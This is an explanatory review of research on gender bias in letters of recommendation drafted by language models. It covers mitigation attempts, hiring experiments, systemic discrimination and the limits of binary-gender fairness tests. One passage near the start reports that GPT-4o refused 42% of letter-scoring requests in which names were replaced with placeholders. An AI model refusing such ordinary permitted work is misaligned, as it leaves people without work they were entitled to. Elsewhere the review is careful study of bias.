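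### Leaving out the name and gender

A recommender can withhold a candidate's name and pronouns from the model by writing "the candidate" in the prompt and adding them to the finished draft. If two candidates' prompts are then identical, any difference between their letters is random. Leaving out the name also removes whatever it suggests about race, so this method does not risk reducing one bias while increasing the other, as a fairness instruction might.

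The closest test, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), had models score Japanese job candidates. Being a woman raised the score by 0.139 points. Replacing the name with a placeholder removed 0.135 points of that increase, but one model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests with placeholders.

Real prompts are rarely identical, however, and a candidate's record often contains clues. A women's college or a fraternity reveals gender directly, and subtler wording can too. The pain-management study cites work on nine models in which résumés without names still revealed demographic identity. The recommender's phrasing also matters. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that names had little effect on models' output, but hedged requests such as "Maybe we could draft an email together?" produced systematically different text. A recommender who describes women more tentatively could therefore carry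 that difference into the draft, even without giving a name.

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such clues from 8,992 letters for applicants to a US anaesthesiology residency. Their study, *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, is the one mentioned earlier in which models guessed applicants' gender. Before training the three models, they replaced names with placeholders and every male word with its female equivalent, so that "he" became "she" and "father" became "mother".

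The 68% accuracy given earlier is no better than always guessing "male", because 69% of the letters were for men. A fairer measure averages the percentage of women's letters and the percentage of men's letters that a model identifies correctly, which gives 50% for guessing. The best model identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men, an average of 57%, so a faint trace of gender remained in the letters.

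Alexander and colleagues next masked the nouns, verbs and adjectives most typical of each gender and retrained the models. The best model's average fell only from 57.3% to 56%, a drop small enough to be due to chance with about 280 women's letters in the test set. Masking seemed to work best on Llama 2, whose average fell to 50%, but that model was labelling almost every letter "male", which also raised its accuracy to 69%. The other two models could still distinguish men's letters from women's.

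The masked words also carried information. *Humanitarian* and *children* were typical of women's letters, and *military* and *combat* were typical of men's. Deleting them could hide an applicant's aid work or army service, and it leaves gaps in sentences. The researchers accept that this makes the method unsuitable for human readers and suggest that a purely technical solution may be impossible.

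### Giving the model more facts

The smaller gender gap in biography-based letters suggests that more detailed prompts may reduce bias. Similarly, in the competence study, gaps between race-gender groups were large when the prompt gave only demographic details. Adding relevant information about an occupation reduced these gaps but did not eliminate them.

A language model can treat men and women differently even when it has a complete record. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, made a male and a female version of the care records of 617 older people in London and had models summarise them. Llama 3's summaries did not differ by gender on any measure. Summaries by Google's Gemma, released in the same year, put more emphasis on men's physical and mental health problems and more often played down women's needs. Both versions contained the same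 facts, so the difference came from which facts the model selected and how it phrased them. A recommender should therefore also check what a drafted letter leaves out.

### Advice for people who write letters

Guidance for recommenders is mostly about checking the draft. Mao and colleagues advise checking that letters for women don't contain too many interpersonal descriptions and that they use words for accomplishment and leadership as readily as letters for men. They also suggest running drafts through a word-counting program or asking a language model to review them. The workshop by Mieso and colleagues teaches faculty to balance agentic and communal language and to use a free online "gender bias calculator", which counts words associated with each gender.

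Nobody has established that this advice improves letters. Of the 74 people who attended the workshop, 50 completed a survey, and all 50 said the workshop was a valuable use of their time. The survey asked what they intended to do, and Mieso and colleagues did not examine any letters written afterwards. Checking a single draft against a word list can reveal an unintended reservation or a letter that only describes how pleasant the candidate is, but not a gender difference that appears only across many letters.

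Balancing the words used for men and women can also become a goal in itself. Leung, Sagar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?*, stress that the aim is not to call women "caring" less often, since every doctor should ideally be caring. On that view, a recommender who notices that only women's letters mention compassion could also mention it for men who have shown it. Leung and colleagues are optimistic about AI drafting, and suggest giving the model a CV or asking it to polish a rough draft. They hold the person who signs the final letter solely responsible for it.

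Institutions can also standardize the letters. Mieso and colleagues cite two studies of human-written letters, one in ear, nose and throat surgery and one in internal medicine, in which a standard format or guidelines reduced gender bias. If a form asks about the same skills for every applicant, the recommender has to supply evidence on each skill, and a model drafting from those answers has less room to write about one candidate's leadership and another's warmth.

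## Whether gendered wording changes who is hired

Rewording or standardising letters changes who gets a place only if selectors respond to the wording. They might skim a letter for its facts and ignore the adjectives, or they might read "hard-working" as a polite way of saying that a woman lacks talent. Most of the evidence comes from letters that people wrote, because researchers can sometimes find out what happened to those candidates.

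### Letters written by people

*Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024) reviews two decades of research on recommendation letters. The early studies mostly found gender differences, including in letters for medical faculty (Trix and Psenka, 2003), chemistry and biochemistry posts (Schmader et al., 2007), geoscience fellowships (Dutt et al., 2016) and assistant professorships (Madera et al., 2018).

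Later results are more mixed. Four studies of letters for medical residencies, published between 2019 and 2022, found little or no difference between men and women. Two of them also looked at race and found that letters for under-represented minorities used fewer standout words or more grindstone words. In a 2023 study of applicants to master's programmes in computer and data science, women's letters were longer, more specific and more positive than men's. A 2022 study of experimental particle physics found few differences, some of them in women's favour.

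Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of words to count. Hirtle and Kovner acknowledge that their results are sensitive to this choice. They removed "work" and "persist" from their grindstone list because economists routinely use both words to describe research.

Even a clear difference in wording would not show that the wording affects who is hired. Stronger candidates tend to get both stronger letters and better jobs, so the two would be correlated even if no employer read the letters. The men and women who apply may also differ in ways that researchers cannot observe.

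### Economists' letters and the jobs that followed

Economics offers unusually good data because new PhDs apply for jobs in the same season and usually send three letters. Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, analysed 8,624 letters for 2,881 candidates who applied to a British research university between 2017 and 2021. They scored the final paragraph of each letter, where the recommender sums up, for ability words and grindstone words. If the paragraph scored above the median on only one of these, they classed the letter as an ability letter or a grindstone letter accordingly.

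Women were about 3.5 percentage points less likely than men to get an ability letter, and 2 to 3 points more likely to get a grindstone letter. Hochleitner and colleagues add in an August 2025 draft that the pattern was much stronger among senior recommenders.

They then looked at the 1,862 candidates who found academic jobs, 28% of them at one of the 200 top-ranked institutions. Among candidates with neutral letters, which stressed neither ability nor hard work, women were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than men to get a job at one of these institutions. That advantage disappeared among candidates with grindstone letters. When the researchers assumed that the type of letter had the same effect for men and women, it seemed to make no difference.

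Hirtle and Kovner studied 6,362 letters for 2,227 candidates who applied to a US policy institution between 2017 and 2020. Letters for men and women were about equally long and had the same share of standout words. The share of grindstone words was about 7% higher for women, but an average letter had only 2.4 such words, so the difference amounts to one extra word in every six letters.

A sentence recommending the candidate to a top department probably matters more than any single adjective. About 13% of men's letters had one, and women's letters were 1.5 percentage points less likely to have one. The gap between Asian and white candidates was much larger, with Asian candidates' letters 4.5 to 6 percentage points less likely to include such a sentence.

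When Hirtle and Kovner compared only letters by the same writer, the differences between letters for men and women were no longer significant. They suggest that much of the 1.5-point gap in top recommendations arises because women get more of their letters from women (22%, against 15% for men), who give fewer top recommendations. But female writers were only 3.4 points less likely to give one, so the 7-point difference in who wrote the letters would explain about a quarter of a point of the gap. The same-writer comparison also drops about 30% of the letters, which makes a small gap harder to detect.

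A top recommendation was associated with a 17-percentage-point higher chance of a first job at a top-20 department, compared with an average chance of 6% for all candidates. Women were more likely than men with similar letters to get these jobs. By a rough calculation, being 1.5 percentage points less likely to receive a top recommendation would lower women's chances by only about a quarter of a percentage point (0.015 × 17), which their advantage over men with similar letters could easily outweigh.

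### Whether better letters cause better jobs

The 17-point figure could reflect the students' talent rather than the effect of their letters. To separate talent from the letter's effect, Hirtle and Kovner relied on some recommenders being more generous than others. Suppose two equally good students at the same university have different advisers, one who calls many students suitable for top departments and one who rarely does. If students with the more generous adviser tend to get better jobs, the letter is a likely reason. Economists call this approach instrumental variables, and the instrument here is the recommender's usual generosity.

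The results were very similar to those of the simpler analysis, and Hirtle and Kovner conclude that better letters probably cause better outcomes. Their conclusion assumes that generous writers do not attract better students and that these writers help students only through their letters. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, an enthusiastic adviser may also call colleagues or introduce the student to journal editors.

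The paper's description also suggests that each writer's average includes the letter being studied. If so, the measure of generosity partly reflects that student's own talent, especially since more than half of the writers had only one letter in the data and many others probably had just a few. This would make the two analyses agree even if letters had no effect. Averaging only the writer's other letters would avoid the problem.

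Even if the conclusion is right, it concerns the strength of letters in general. A top recommendation is an explicit judgement about where a candidate belongs, and employers could act on it without responding to "diligent" differently from "brilliant".

### Recruiters choosing between letters

An experiment can isolate the effect of wording by giving the same candidate different letters. In July 2022, Hochleitner and colleagues emailed 13,185 academic economists, of whom 1,020 completed a survey. Half acted as recruiters and half as referees, the people who write references. Everyone saw a short profile of an imaginary job candidate, called either Julia or Thomas.

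Each recruiter read three closing paragraphs for the candidate that differed in only three sentences. One version stressed ability ("bright and creative"), one stressed hard work ("extremely hardworking"), and one was neutral. The recruiter chose the version most likely to persuade them to offer an interview.

A second experiment tested 959 recruiters and 959 referees from the general public, all with degrees, and paid them according to their decisions. The recruiters chose among three candidates of the same gender who had different letters, and earned more if the candidate they chose did well in a quiz. The table shows which letter recruiters preferred.

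| Recruiters | Candidate | Ability | Grindstone | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | Woman | 60.8% | 20.9% | 18.3% |
| Economists | Man | 56.2% | 25.9% | 17.9% |
| Online sample | Woman | 60.7% | 28.0% | 11.3% |
| Online sample | Man | 54.5% | 31.5% | 14.0% |

Recruiters clearly preferred ability letters for both genders, so the wording does affect which letter they favour. The preference was somewhat stronger when the candidate was a woman, but the evidence for this is weaker. At a lenient 10% threshold, the gender difference for ability letters was significant only in the online sample, and the difference for grindstone letters was significant only among the economists.

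These percentages show which of three letters people picked, not how often candidates were hired, and no recruiter had to choose between a man and a woman. Making people pick one letter can also exaggerate a slight preference. When the economists rated how likely they were to interview the candidate, the median was 9 out of 10 with each letter. For a candidate this strong, the wording may have made little difference to getting an interview.

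Referees chose which of the three letters to send, and their choices did not differ significantly by the candidate's gender in either experiment. Hochleitner and colleagues then split the economists by whether they knew of recent research on gender in economics. Economists unaware of the research were 14 percentage points less likely to choose the ability letter for a woman than for a man, while those aware of it were 13 percentage points more likely to choose it for a woman.

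The online experiment had a similar split. Among referees who thought that women succeed more through effort or men more through ability, 69% gave the ability letter to men who had answered seven quiz questions correctly, and 35% gave it to women with the same score. But when the researchers registered the studies, they had not planned to divide people by their views on gender, so these results need repeating.

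Many referees also misjudged what recruiters wanted. About 66% of the economists thought the ability letter would work best for a woman and 71% thought so for a man, but recruiters preferred it, if anything, more strongly for women. After Hochleitner and colleagues accounted for these beliefs, the gender differences in letter choice were no longer significant. Some referees may therefore weaken a woman's letter while trying to help her, and telling them which letters work could be a simple remedy.

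### Direct and systemic discrimination

An employer who treats identical applications the same way can still pass on discrimination from an earlier stage. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in *Systemic Discrimination*, divide total discrimination into two parts. Direct discrimination is treating people differently when their applications are the same apart from gender or race. Systemic discrimination arises when earlier decisions have made the applications of equally qualified people different.

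A legal example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma for internal transfers. The rule applied to everyone, but it excluded capable Black workers who lacked a diploma partly because of discrimination in schools. The Court found the requirement discriminatory because the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the job.

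For reference letters, the two parts can be written as a sum. Let p be the share of women (w) or men (m) who get a certain type of letter, and h the proportion hired among those with that letter. Adding over all types of letter gives

Total gap = Σ p_w h_w − Σ p_m h_m

Direct part = Σ p_w (h_w − h_m)

Systemic part = Σ (p_w − p_m) h_m

A positive number favours women. Suppose an employer hires 60% of women and 55% of men with strong letters, and 40% of women and 35% of men with weak ones. The direct part is +5 points. But if half of the women and 80% of the men have strong letters, the employer hires 50% of the women and 51% of the men overall. The systemic part is −6 points, which more than cancels the direct part.

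Bohren and colleagues measured both parts of racial discrimination by sending invented applications to car-parts and car-sales firms. Among applicants with no work experience, 25.6% of those with typically white names got a call back, compared with 13.2% of those with typically Black names. Among experienced applicants, the figures were 31% and 27%. A study of experienced applicants alone would have found only the 4-point gap and missed the earlier discrimination that made it harder for Black applicants to gain experience. In a place with a typical number of vacancies, this earlier disadvantage accounted for about half of the total discrimination.

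Hochleitner and colleagues applied the same division to their own experiments by randomly matching referees' letters with recruiters' choices. The results are in percentage points.

| Referees | Total | Direct | Systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All economists | 1.12 | 3.13 | −2.01 |
| Economists who knew the gender research | 7.63 | 3.40 | 4.23 |
| Economists who did not | −4.65 | 2.79 | −7.44 |
| Whole online sample | 1.34 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
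| Online, stereotyped views | −5.21 | 0.99 | −6.19 |
| Online, other views | 4.13 | 0.10 | 4.03 |

They conclude that recruiters favoured women but that poorer letters undermined this advantage. The letters cancelled about two thirds of the advantage among all the economists, but slightly helped women in the whole online sample. The table gives no margins of error, and the −2.01 comes from differences in letter choice that were not statistically significant.

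The direct part is also a poor measure of whether recruiters favour women. Every recruiter picked one of three letters, so the percentages add up to 100 for both Julia and Thomas, and the differences between them add up to zero (+4.6, −5.0 and +0.4 points among the economists). If referees had used the three letters equally often, the direct part would have been zero however much recruiters preferred women. It was positive because recruiters picked the ability letter more often for Julia than for Thomas, and referees used that letter more often than the grindstone letter.

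Other results in the same study are better evidence of a preference for women. Economists rated Julia about half a point higher than Thomas on the 10-point interview scale, whichever letter they considered. Online recruiters who judged one candidate at a time were also more likely to hire a woman.

Warning readers about gendered wording may not be enough to make them correct for it. In an earlier draft from 2023, Bohren and colleagues told hiring managers about racial discrimination in entry-level hiring and how it had affected the work histories on the résumés in front of them. The managers still rated résumés with Black names and the resulting work histories about a fifth of a standard deviation lower, mostly because of the work histories. The experiment did not involve letters.

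### ChatGPT letters read by hiring managers

The most direct evidence on generated letters comes from another experiment in the 2024 draft. Bohren and colleagues wanted to know how gendered letters affect hiring, but real letters describe people with different records, so they had ChatGPT write the letters. They cited Wan and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT reproduces the gender differences found in letters written by people. The draft does not specify the version of ChatGPT.

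One study used four fictional applicants for technical jobs, two men and two women. One man and one woman had identical records in mechanical engineering, and the other two had identical records in computer science. ChatGPT wrote a 300-word letter for each from résumé-style notes. In one example, Matthew "independently spearheaded projects", while Emily "reliably developed and maintained software applications".

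The researchers then recruited 296 hiring managers with experience of filling such jobs. Each manager read the résumés and letters of four candidates, rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to move each one forward, and estimated an hourly wage. To encourage honest answers, the researchers promised to use the ratings to match managers with similar real applicants. There were three sets of materials:

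- Set A had a man's name and a letter written for a man.
- Set B had a woman's name and a letter written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed.
- Set C had a woman's name and a letter written for a woman.

Comparing A with B isolates the effect of the candidate's gender, and comparing B with C isolates the effect of the wording. The table shows how many standard deviations lower the second set scored.

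| Comparison | What changed | Hiring rating | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | Name and pronouns | Not significant | Not significant |
| B with C | Wording of the letter | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| A with C | Both | 0.29 | 0.31 |

Managers treated men and women almost equally when the letters were the same, but gave women lower ratings and wage offers when using the letters ChatGPT had written for women. The wording accounted for nearly all of the gap in hiring ratings. Its effect on wages was larger than the total wage gap, because managers offered slightly more to women than to men with the same letter.

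This shows that differences in generated letters can change hiring managers' judgements. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT's ordinary letters do so, because most of the letters in the study were made to resemble an initial set. The researchers generated one letter per candidate and checked that the men's letters were more formal, positive and agentic. They then asked ChatGPT for more letters with similar sentiment and types of words, until they had 25 per candidate.

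All 50 letters for women therefore imitate two originals, and all 50 for men imitate two others. One of the women's originals could have been weak by chance, which would have made its imitations weak too. To solve this problem, the researchers would need many letters that ChatGPT had written independently, and adding more managers would not help.

The effect that Bohren and colleagues found also seems too large to come from a typical difference in agency alone. In Wan and colleagues' 2023 study, men's and women's letters from ChatGPT differed in agency by about 0.27 standard deviations. If Bohren and colleagues' letters differed by the same amount, and agency alone explained their result, a letter one standard deviation more agentic would have to raise a candidate's rating by a whole standard deviation, which is implausibly large for a change in emphasis. Either these letters differed more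 than usual, or managers responded to something else.

Bohren and colleagues tested the second possibility by counting ability, leadership, standout and agentic words, following Kaplan and colleagues' method. These counts explained almost none of the gap between sets A and C. When they were controlled for, women's hiring ratings were still half a point lower and their wages $12.80 an hour lower. This suggests that managers noticed something in the letters that the usual word lists don't capture.

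However, the test's estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect of the listed words entirely. For the hiring rating, all four estimated effects are smaller than their standard errors. The analysis also used only 441 ratings, although 296 managers rating four candidates each should have produced nearly 800 for two of the three sets.

### Language models as readers

Some employers now use language models to screen applications, so the first reader of a generated letter may be a model. Researchers test these models with a method adapted from older studies of human employers, changing the name on an otherwise identical application. Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) used this method to audit GPT-3.5 in *The Silicone Ceiling*.

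In such tests, newer models tend to favour women slightly. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found moderate differences in favour of women and of candidates who were not white, and the pattern persisted when they varied the experiment. Most of the models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also favoured women.

A model that favours women when it reads applications can still stereotype them when it writes letters. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that the preference comes from post-training, a later stage of training in which developers try to correct bias, but they did not establish the cause. Bias is easier to correct in scores than in letters. A developer can give a model two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name, see that the woman's score is lower, and train the model to correct it. But a letter contains hundreds of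 word choices, and someone rating one letter at a time would have no reason to mark it down for calling a woman reliable. The model could therefore keep using stereotyped wording it learned from its original training text.

The gendered wording and the preference for women could have the same source. If a model associates women with diligence and cooperation, it may describe them in those terms and also rate them as good employees. Its preference for women would then also reflect a stereotype. Testing the same model on both tasks before and after post-training would help to distinguish these explanations.

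Name-swapping tests measure only direct discrimination. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment in which five models scored about 361,000 invented résumés with randomly assigned education, skills and work experience, and names chosen to signal gender and race. Because of the random assignment, men and women had equally good résumés on average, so the experiment could not detect a disadvantage already in the text.

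If one model writes the letters and another reads them, the result depends on both. If the reading model favours women, that might make up for weaker letters about them, or it might add to an advantage they already have if the model also rates communal language highly. The closest test so far is the experiment that Bot Mutiny summarised, in which models screened résumés written by models and the direction of the gender gap varied by occupation. Nobody appears to have run the same test with reference letters.

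### Testing ordinary generated letters

No published trial appears to show that the usual gender differences in generated letters change human decisions. Bohren and colleagues came closest, and their design would need only a few changes to test this. A current model would write letters for many different candidates, each from a fresh request, and the researchers would use the letters without first checking them for bias. Recommenders would edit half of the drafts as they normally would, to show how much of the gendered wording remains.

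The trial should also include a fourth set of materials, with a man's name and a letter written for a woman. If these letters hurt men as much as women, the problem is weak wording that women get more often. If they hurt only women, readers are interpreting the same words differently depending on the candidate's gender.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose letters for men and women differ by 0.2 standard deviations on whatever quality readers care about, and a difference of one standard deviation in that quality changes a candidate's rating by 0.25. The average effect on ratings would then be 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a simple comparison of two groups needs about

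n = 15.7 / d²

ratings in each group, which here is about 6,300. If each manager rated four candidates, comparing two groups would take more than 3,100 managers, about ten times as many as Bohren and colleagues recruited.

An effect this small could still matter when selection is competitive. If ratings follow a bell curve and an employer takes the top 10% of candidates, lowering women's ratings by 0.05 standard deviations would reduce each woman's chance of selection from 10% to about 9.2%, so about one in twelve of the women who would otherwise have been chosen would be rejected.

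## Why most fairness tests compare only men and women

A trial like that would compare letters for men with letters for women, as almost every study described so far does. A test that compares only men with women, or "he" with "she", is a binary-gender evaluation. It leaves out non-binary candidates and seldom accounts for whether a candidate is trans.

### Counts from reviews of the field

Testing only two genders is common well beyond studies of reference letters, in other research on gender bias in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language software. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) covered 304 papers and put the treatment of gender as binary first among four core limitations of the research. *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) examined 126 papers collected in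 2020 and a random sample of 50 newer ones. The methods allowed for only two genders in 118 papers of the first set (94%) and 41 of the second (82%).

The reviewers could not classify seven of the eight other papers in the first set because those papers said too little about what they meant by gender. The eighth, *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019), built a test from text by and about trans people. It also examined 150 papers and found that the vast majority assumed two genders, including two papers by one of its own authors.

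*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias published over ten years in four leading research venues. Of the 151 that studied gender, 138 (91%) considered only two genders, and 114 of those mentioned this as a limitation. In Devinney and colleagues' review, only about a fifth of the papers in the first set and a third in the second acknowledged that gender is not binary without changing their methods to match. The two reviews cover overlapping years and differ in how their papers were selected, so they do not establish a trend. But they suggest that researchers find it much easier to acknowledge the limitation than to test more than two genders.

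### What the letter studies say about it

The four main studies of generated letters follow the same pattern.

| Study | How the prompts indicated gender | What the researchers say about using two genders |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | "Male" or "female" with a name, or a biography with *he* or *she* | Too few datasets and too little earlier research |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 100 men's names and 100 women's names | The name lists repeat a gender binary |
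| Wan and Chang | "Male" or "female", with a name | Too little information in the available datasets |
| Mao and colleagues | Hannah (*she*) or Eric (*he*), then Alex with either pronoun | Not among the stated limitations |

The shortage of datasets only partly explains why most tests compare only men and women. Wan and colleagues took their biographies from a collection that records only men and women, but they also requested letters based on bare descriptions, and no dataset limited what they could write in those prompts.

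Wan and Chang created their 2,400 letter prompts by filling in a template, using names that ChatGPT suggested. Adding "non-binary" as a third gender, with the same numbers of names, ages, occupations and racial groups, would have required 1,200 more prompts and no new data about real people. Mao and colleagues already had 30 prompts about an applicant called Alex, so testing the pronoun *they* would have required only 30 more letters.

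### Where the two categories come from

The gender categories in some tests come from official records. Kaplan and colleagues took their names from the US Social Security Administration's lists of popular names for men and women, because they expected a chatbot to have learned similar associations between names and gender. They acknowledge that names do not divide neatly by gender. Ryan, for example, is on the men's list but is now common for any gender. A popularity list would also miss many names that non-binary people choose for themselves, which can be ordinary nouns, words from nature or single letters.

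Official records are a more serious obstacle in other research. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares a model's assumptions about 15 occupations with US labour statistics for 2025, which count only men and women. They have no figure for non-binary accountants, so there is nothing to compare the model with. A letter study does not need such a figure because it compares letters written from the same facts with each other.

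Word lists also tend to pair a male term with a female one, such as *king* and *queen*, which leaves no place for a third term. A review by Devinney and colleagues found 35 papers that used such pairs. The program that Wan and colleagues used to turn a woman's biography into a man's also swapped paired words, replacing *she* with *he*. Replacing *she* with *they* is harder because the verbs change too ("she leads" becomes "they lead") and some sentences become ambiguous. Some lists also exclude trans people. Several papers in the review used a list of words supposedly tied to gender by definition, which included *uterus* and *testosterone*.

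The usual statistics, such as the t-test, Cohen's d and the odds ratio, compare exactly two groups, so a researcher with three groups has to compare them in pairs or use another method. This is a small obstacle, because Wan and Chang's variance score works for any number of groups, and they used it for eight combinations of race and gender.

In *Some Myths About Bias*, Calado objects that methods that represent words as series of numbers assume the relation between genders is symmetrical and zero-sum, so that whatever favours one gender counts against the other. On that view, a gap of zero means fairness. But a model with no gap between men and women can still treat non-binary candidates worse, for example if the share of agentic sentences is 55% in letters for men and for women but 40% in letters for non-binary candidates.

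Text about non-binary people is scarce. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) reports pronoun counts from the English Wikipedia of March 2021. *He* appeared over 15 million times, *she* 4.8 million times, *they* 4.9 million times and *xe* about 4,500 times. The counts for *they* and *xe* overstate how often the text refers to non-binary people, since many uses of *they* were plural and *Xe* was usually the name of an organisation. The Non-Binary Wiki has suitable biographies, but most are short and about people from Western countries.

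Research on human-written letters also compared men and women. Kaplan and colleagues used reviews of that research to choose their word lists and to predict which categories of words would be more common in women's letters and which in men's. Neither the reviews nor the theory behind agentic and communal language predicts what a biased letter for a non-binary candidate would contain. A researcher could still compare the letters, but without knowing which differences to expect.

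Finally, some researchers test only two genders because earlier studies did. Devinney and colleagues quote one paper in which the researchers "follow the literature and address only binary gender", and another in which they assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets". *GKnow* (2026) still considers only two genders, partly because most related work does. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German, cites "current methodological constraints". Devinney and colleagues warn that when researchers mention technical limits without specifying them, readers may suspect that nobody tried to overcome them.

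*GKnow* gives another reason: the models it tests rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns. This is a problem for some studies, since researchers cannot study how a model produces a word it almost never produces. But it is also evidence of a problem for people who use those pronouns, so it is an odd reason to leave them out of research on bias. Dev and colleagues describe how the problem can perpetuate itself. Models learn from text that seldom mentions non-binary people, people read and reuse what the models write, and the next models learn from that.

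### The argument against testing only two genders

The case against relying on binary-gender evaluations can be set out in four steps:

1. A test supports claims only about the groups it includes.
2. Some harms to trans and non-binary people differ in kind from the differences between letters for men and letters for women.
3. A binary-gender evaluation does not measure those harms.
4. A model can therefore pass such an evaluation and still harm trans and non-binary people.

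Ghosh and Wilson found that some researchers used gender as a convenient example of bias and expected their findings to apply to other kinds. A gap between men and women would be a good proxy for other kinds of bias if the models that treat men and women alike also treated everyone else alike.

In *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025), a model's result for men and women did not predict its result for neopronouns. The paper measured how older models that fill in a missing word associated personality traits with different groups. Models in the ALBERT family showed no bias between men and women but a small to medium bias against neopronouns. Most of the other models showed little or no bias against neopronouns. Larger models had more bias between men and women than smaller ones, but less against neopronouns. Most of these effects were small, and none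 of the models writes letters.

A test that compares only men and women can also find one gap and miss a larger one. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested two models that recommended university programmes to users with different profiles. Both models matched men's interests better than women's, but one of them, Gemma, did worst for transgender users. It might, for example, recommend social work to a transgender user who asked about computer science. The study treats "transgender" as a category alongside male and female, although many trans people are men or women, so the result shows how Gemma responds to the label.

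### What non-binary people reported

The best support for the second premise comes from people who experience the harms. Dev and colleagues surveyed 19 non-binary people familiar with AI, recruiting them through social media and the mailing lists of universities and other organisations. The survey was anonymous and unpaid, and every question was optional. Respondents tried public demonstrations of three kinds of language software, then answered open questions about whether each could have undesirable outcomes for non-binary people. The researchers gave no examples of harm, to avoid suggesting answers.

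The survey covered three language tasks: named-entity recognition, which finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text; coreference resolution, which works out whom or what a word such as *they* refers to; and machine translation. Respondents rated the severity of representational and allocational harms from 1 (no impact on lives) to 5 (significantly hinders lives). The table shows the number of ratings of 4 or 5.

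| Software | Could think of undesirable outcomes | Representational harm rated 4 or 5 | Allocational harm rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named-entity recognition | 16 of 19 | 4 of 17 | 6 of 16 |
| Coreference resolution | 16 of 19 | 9 of 17 | 7 of 14 |
| Machine translation | 17 of 19 | 11 of 17 | 8 of 15 |

Misgendering was a common concern with all three. Several other examples are relevant to job applications. One respondent gave the coreference software a sentence about a footballer called Alice Smith, followed by "They scored the most goals of any player last season." The software took *they* to mean the team. Respondents pointed out that the same mistake in hiring could credit a non-binary person's achievements to a group. They also worried that a résumé scanner might reject an application because it did not recognise the person's chosen name as a name.

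A letter could be full of agentic language and still use the wrong pronoun throughout, or leave a reader unsure whether "they won the prize" means the candidate or the candidate's laboratory. Word counts and agency classifiers would give such a letter a high score because they don't measure these pronoun problems.

The survey is weak evidence of how common or serious the harms are. Of its 19 respondents, 17 were white, none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx, and most were researchers, software engineers or students. People who answer a survey about harms to non-binary people may also be more concerned about those harms than others are. The main question was whether respondents could think of undesirable outcomes, so the survey did not measure how often anyone had experienced one. Dev and colleagues regard it as a first trial of the survey's design. But the second premise is only that such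 harms exist, and a few clear examples from people who know the problem are enough to show that. Nobody was asked about reference letters, though, and newer software may handle *they* much better than the 2021 demonstrations did.

Dev and colleagues' experiments also suggest that the biases differ in kind. In GloVe, an older system that represents words as series of numbers, *man* and *woman* were both closely associated with occupations such as doctor and nurse. *Nonbinary* had almost no association with most occupations, because the word appeared too rarely in the training text for the system to learn much about it. A test for occupational stereotypes would therefore find little bias against non-binary people and miss the problem that the system barely represents them.

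### What a two-gender test leaves unmeasured

Mao and colleagues' results illustrate the third premise. Across both rounds, their check of 120 letters found no female words in letters for men or male words in letters for women, and so no pronouns of the wrong gender. This is reassuring for candidates who use *he* or *she*, but it does not show what ChatGPT would do with *they* or *xe*. BERT, a much older model that Dev and colleagues tested, did far worse with those pronouns than with *he* and *she*.

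Binary evaluations do cover some trans people. A trans woman called Hannah who uses *she* would get the same prompt as any other Hannah, and so the same range of letters. Her letters could differ if the supplied material reveals that she is trans, for instance because an early publication is under a former name. A model might then use that name in the letter, or disclose that she is trans to an employer she has not told. Respondents to the survey raised this danger for software that links records about a person. Comparing letters for Hannah and Eric would not reveal the problem, because neither biography contains anything to disclose.

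It follows from the premises that a model *can* pass the test and still do harm, but finding out how often current models do so requires measurements. The first premise alone limits what researchers may claim. Those who run a study like Mao and colleagues' can report that letters for men and women barely differed in agentic language, but not that the model has no gender bias. Whether researchers should also test more groups depends on what resources this would require and what they would lose by it.

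### The case for binary tests

A binary evaluation lets researchers compare its results with decades of work on human-written letters. To find out whether ChatGPT is more biased than the professors it might replace as letter writers, they need to use the same groups and measures for both. Adding a third group of generated letters would not affect the comparison for men and women, but the third group would have no human baseline until someone collected one.

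Statistical power is a serious problem for studies of real letters. An admissions office may have thousands of letters for men and women but only a handful for applicants it knows to be non-binary, which is too few to estimate an average precisely. Studies of generated letters don't have this problem, because the researcher decides how many letters to request.

The extra cost is easy to estimate. Three groups make three pairs, so a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, the requirement then rises from 15.7/d² to

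n ≈ 20.9 / d²

letters in each group. For d = 0.27, the estimated gap in agentic language in Wan and colleagues' ChatGPT letters, two groups would need about 430 letters in total and three would need about 860. Wan and colleagues generated 6,028 letters with ChatGPT alone, so doubling the smaller number is hardly an obstacle.

Researchers still need believable candidates, however many letters they generate, because a thousand letters from one unrealistic biography give a precise answer about that biography and little about any other. Human readers are also scarce. The trial described earlier, with more than 3,100 hiring managers, would need about twice as many to compare three groups in pairs. Statistical power therefore remains a good reason to start with two groups in experiments on selection.

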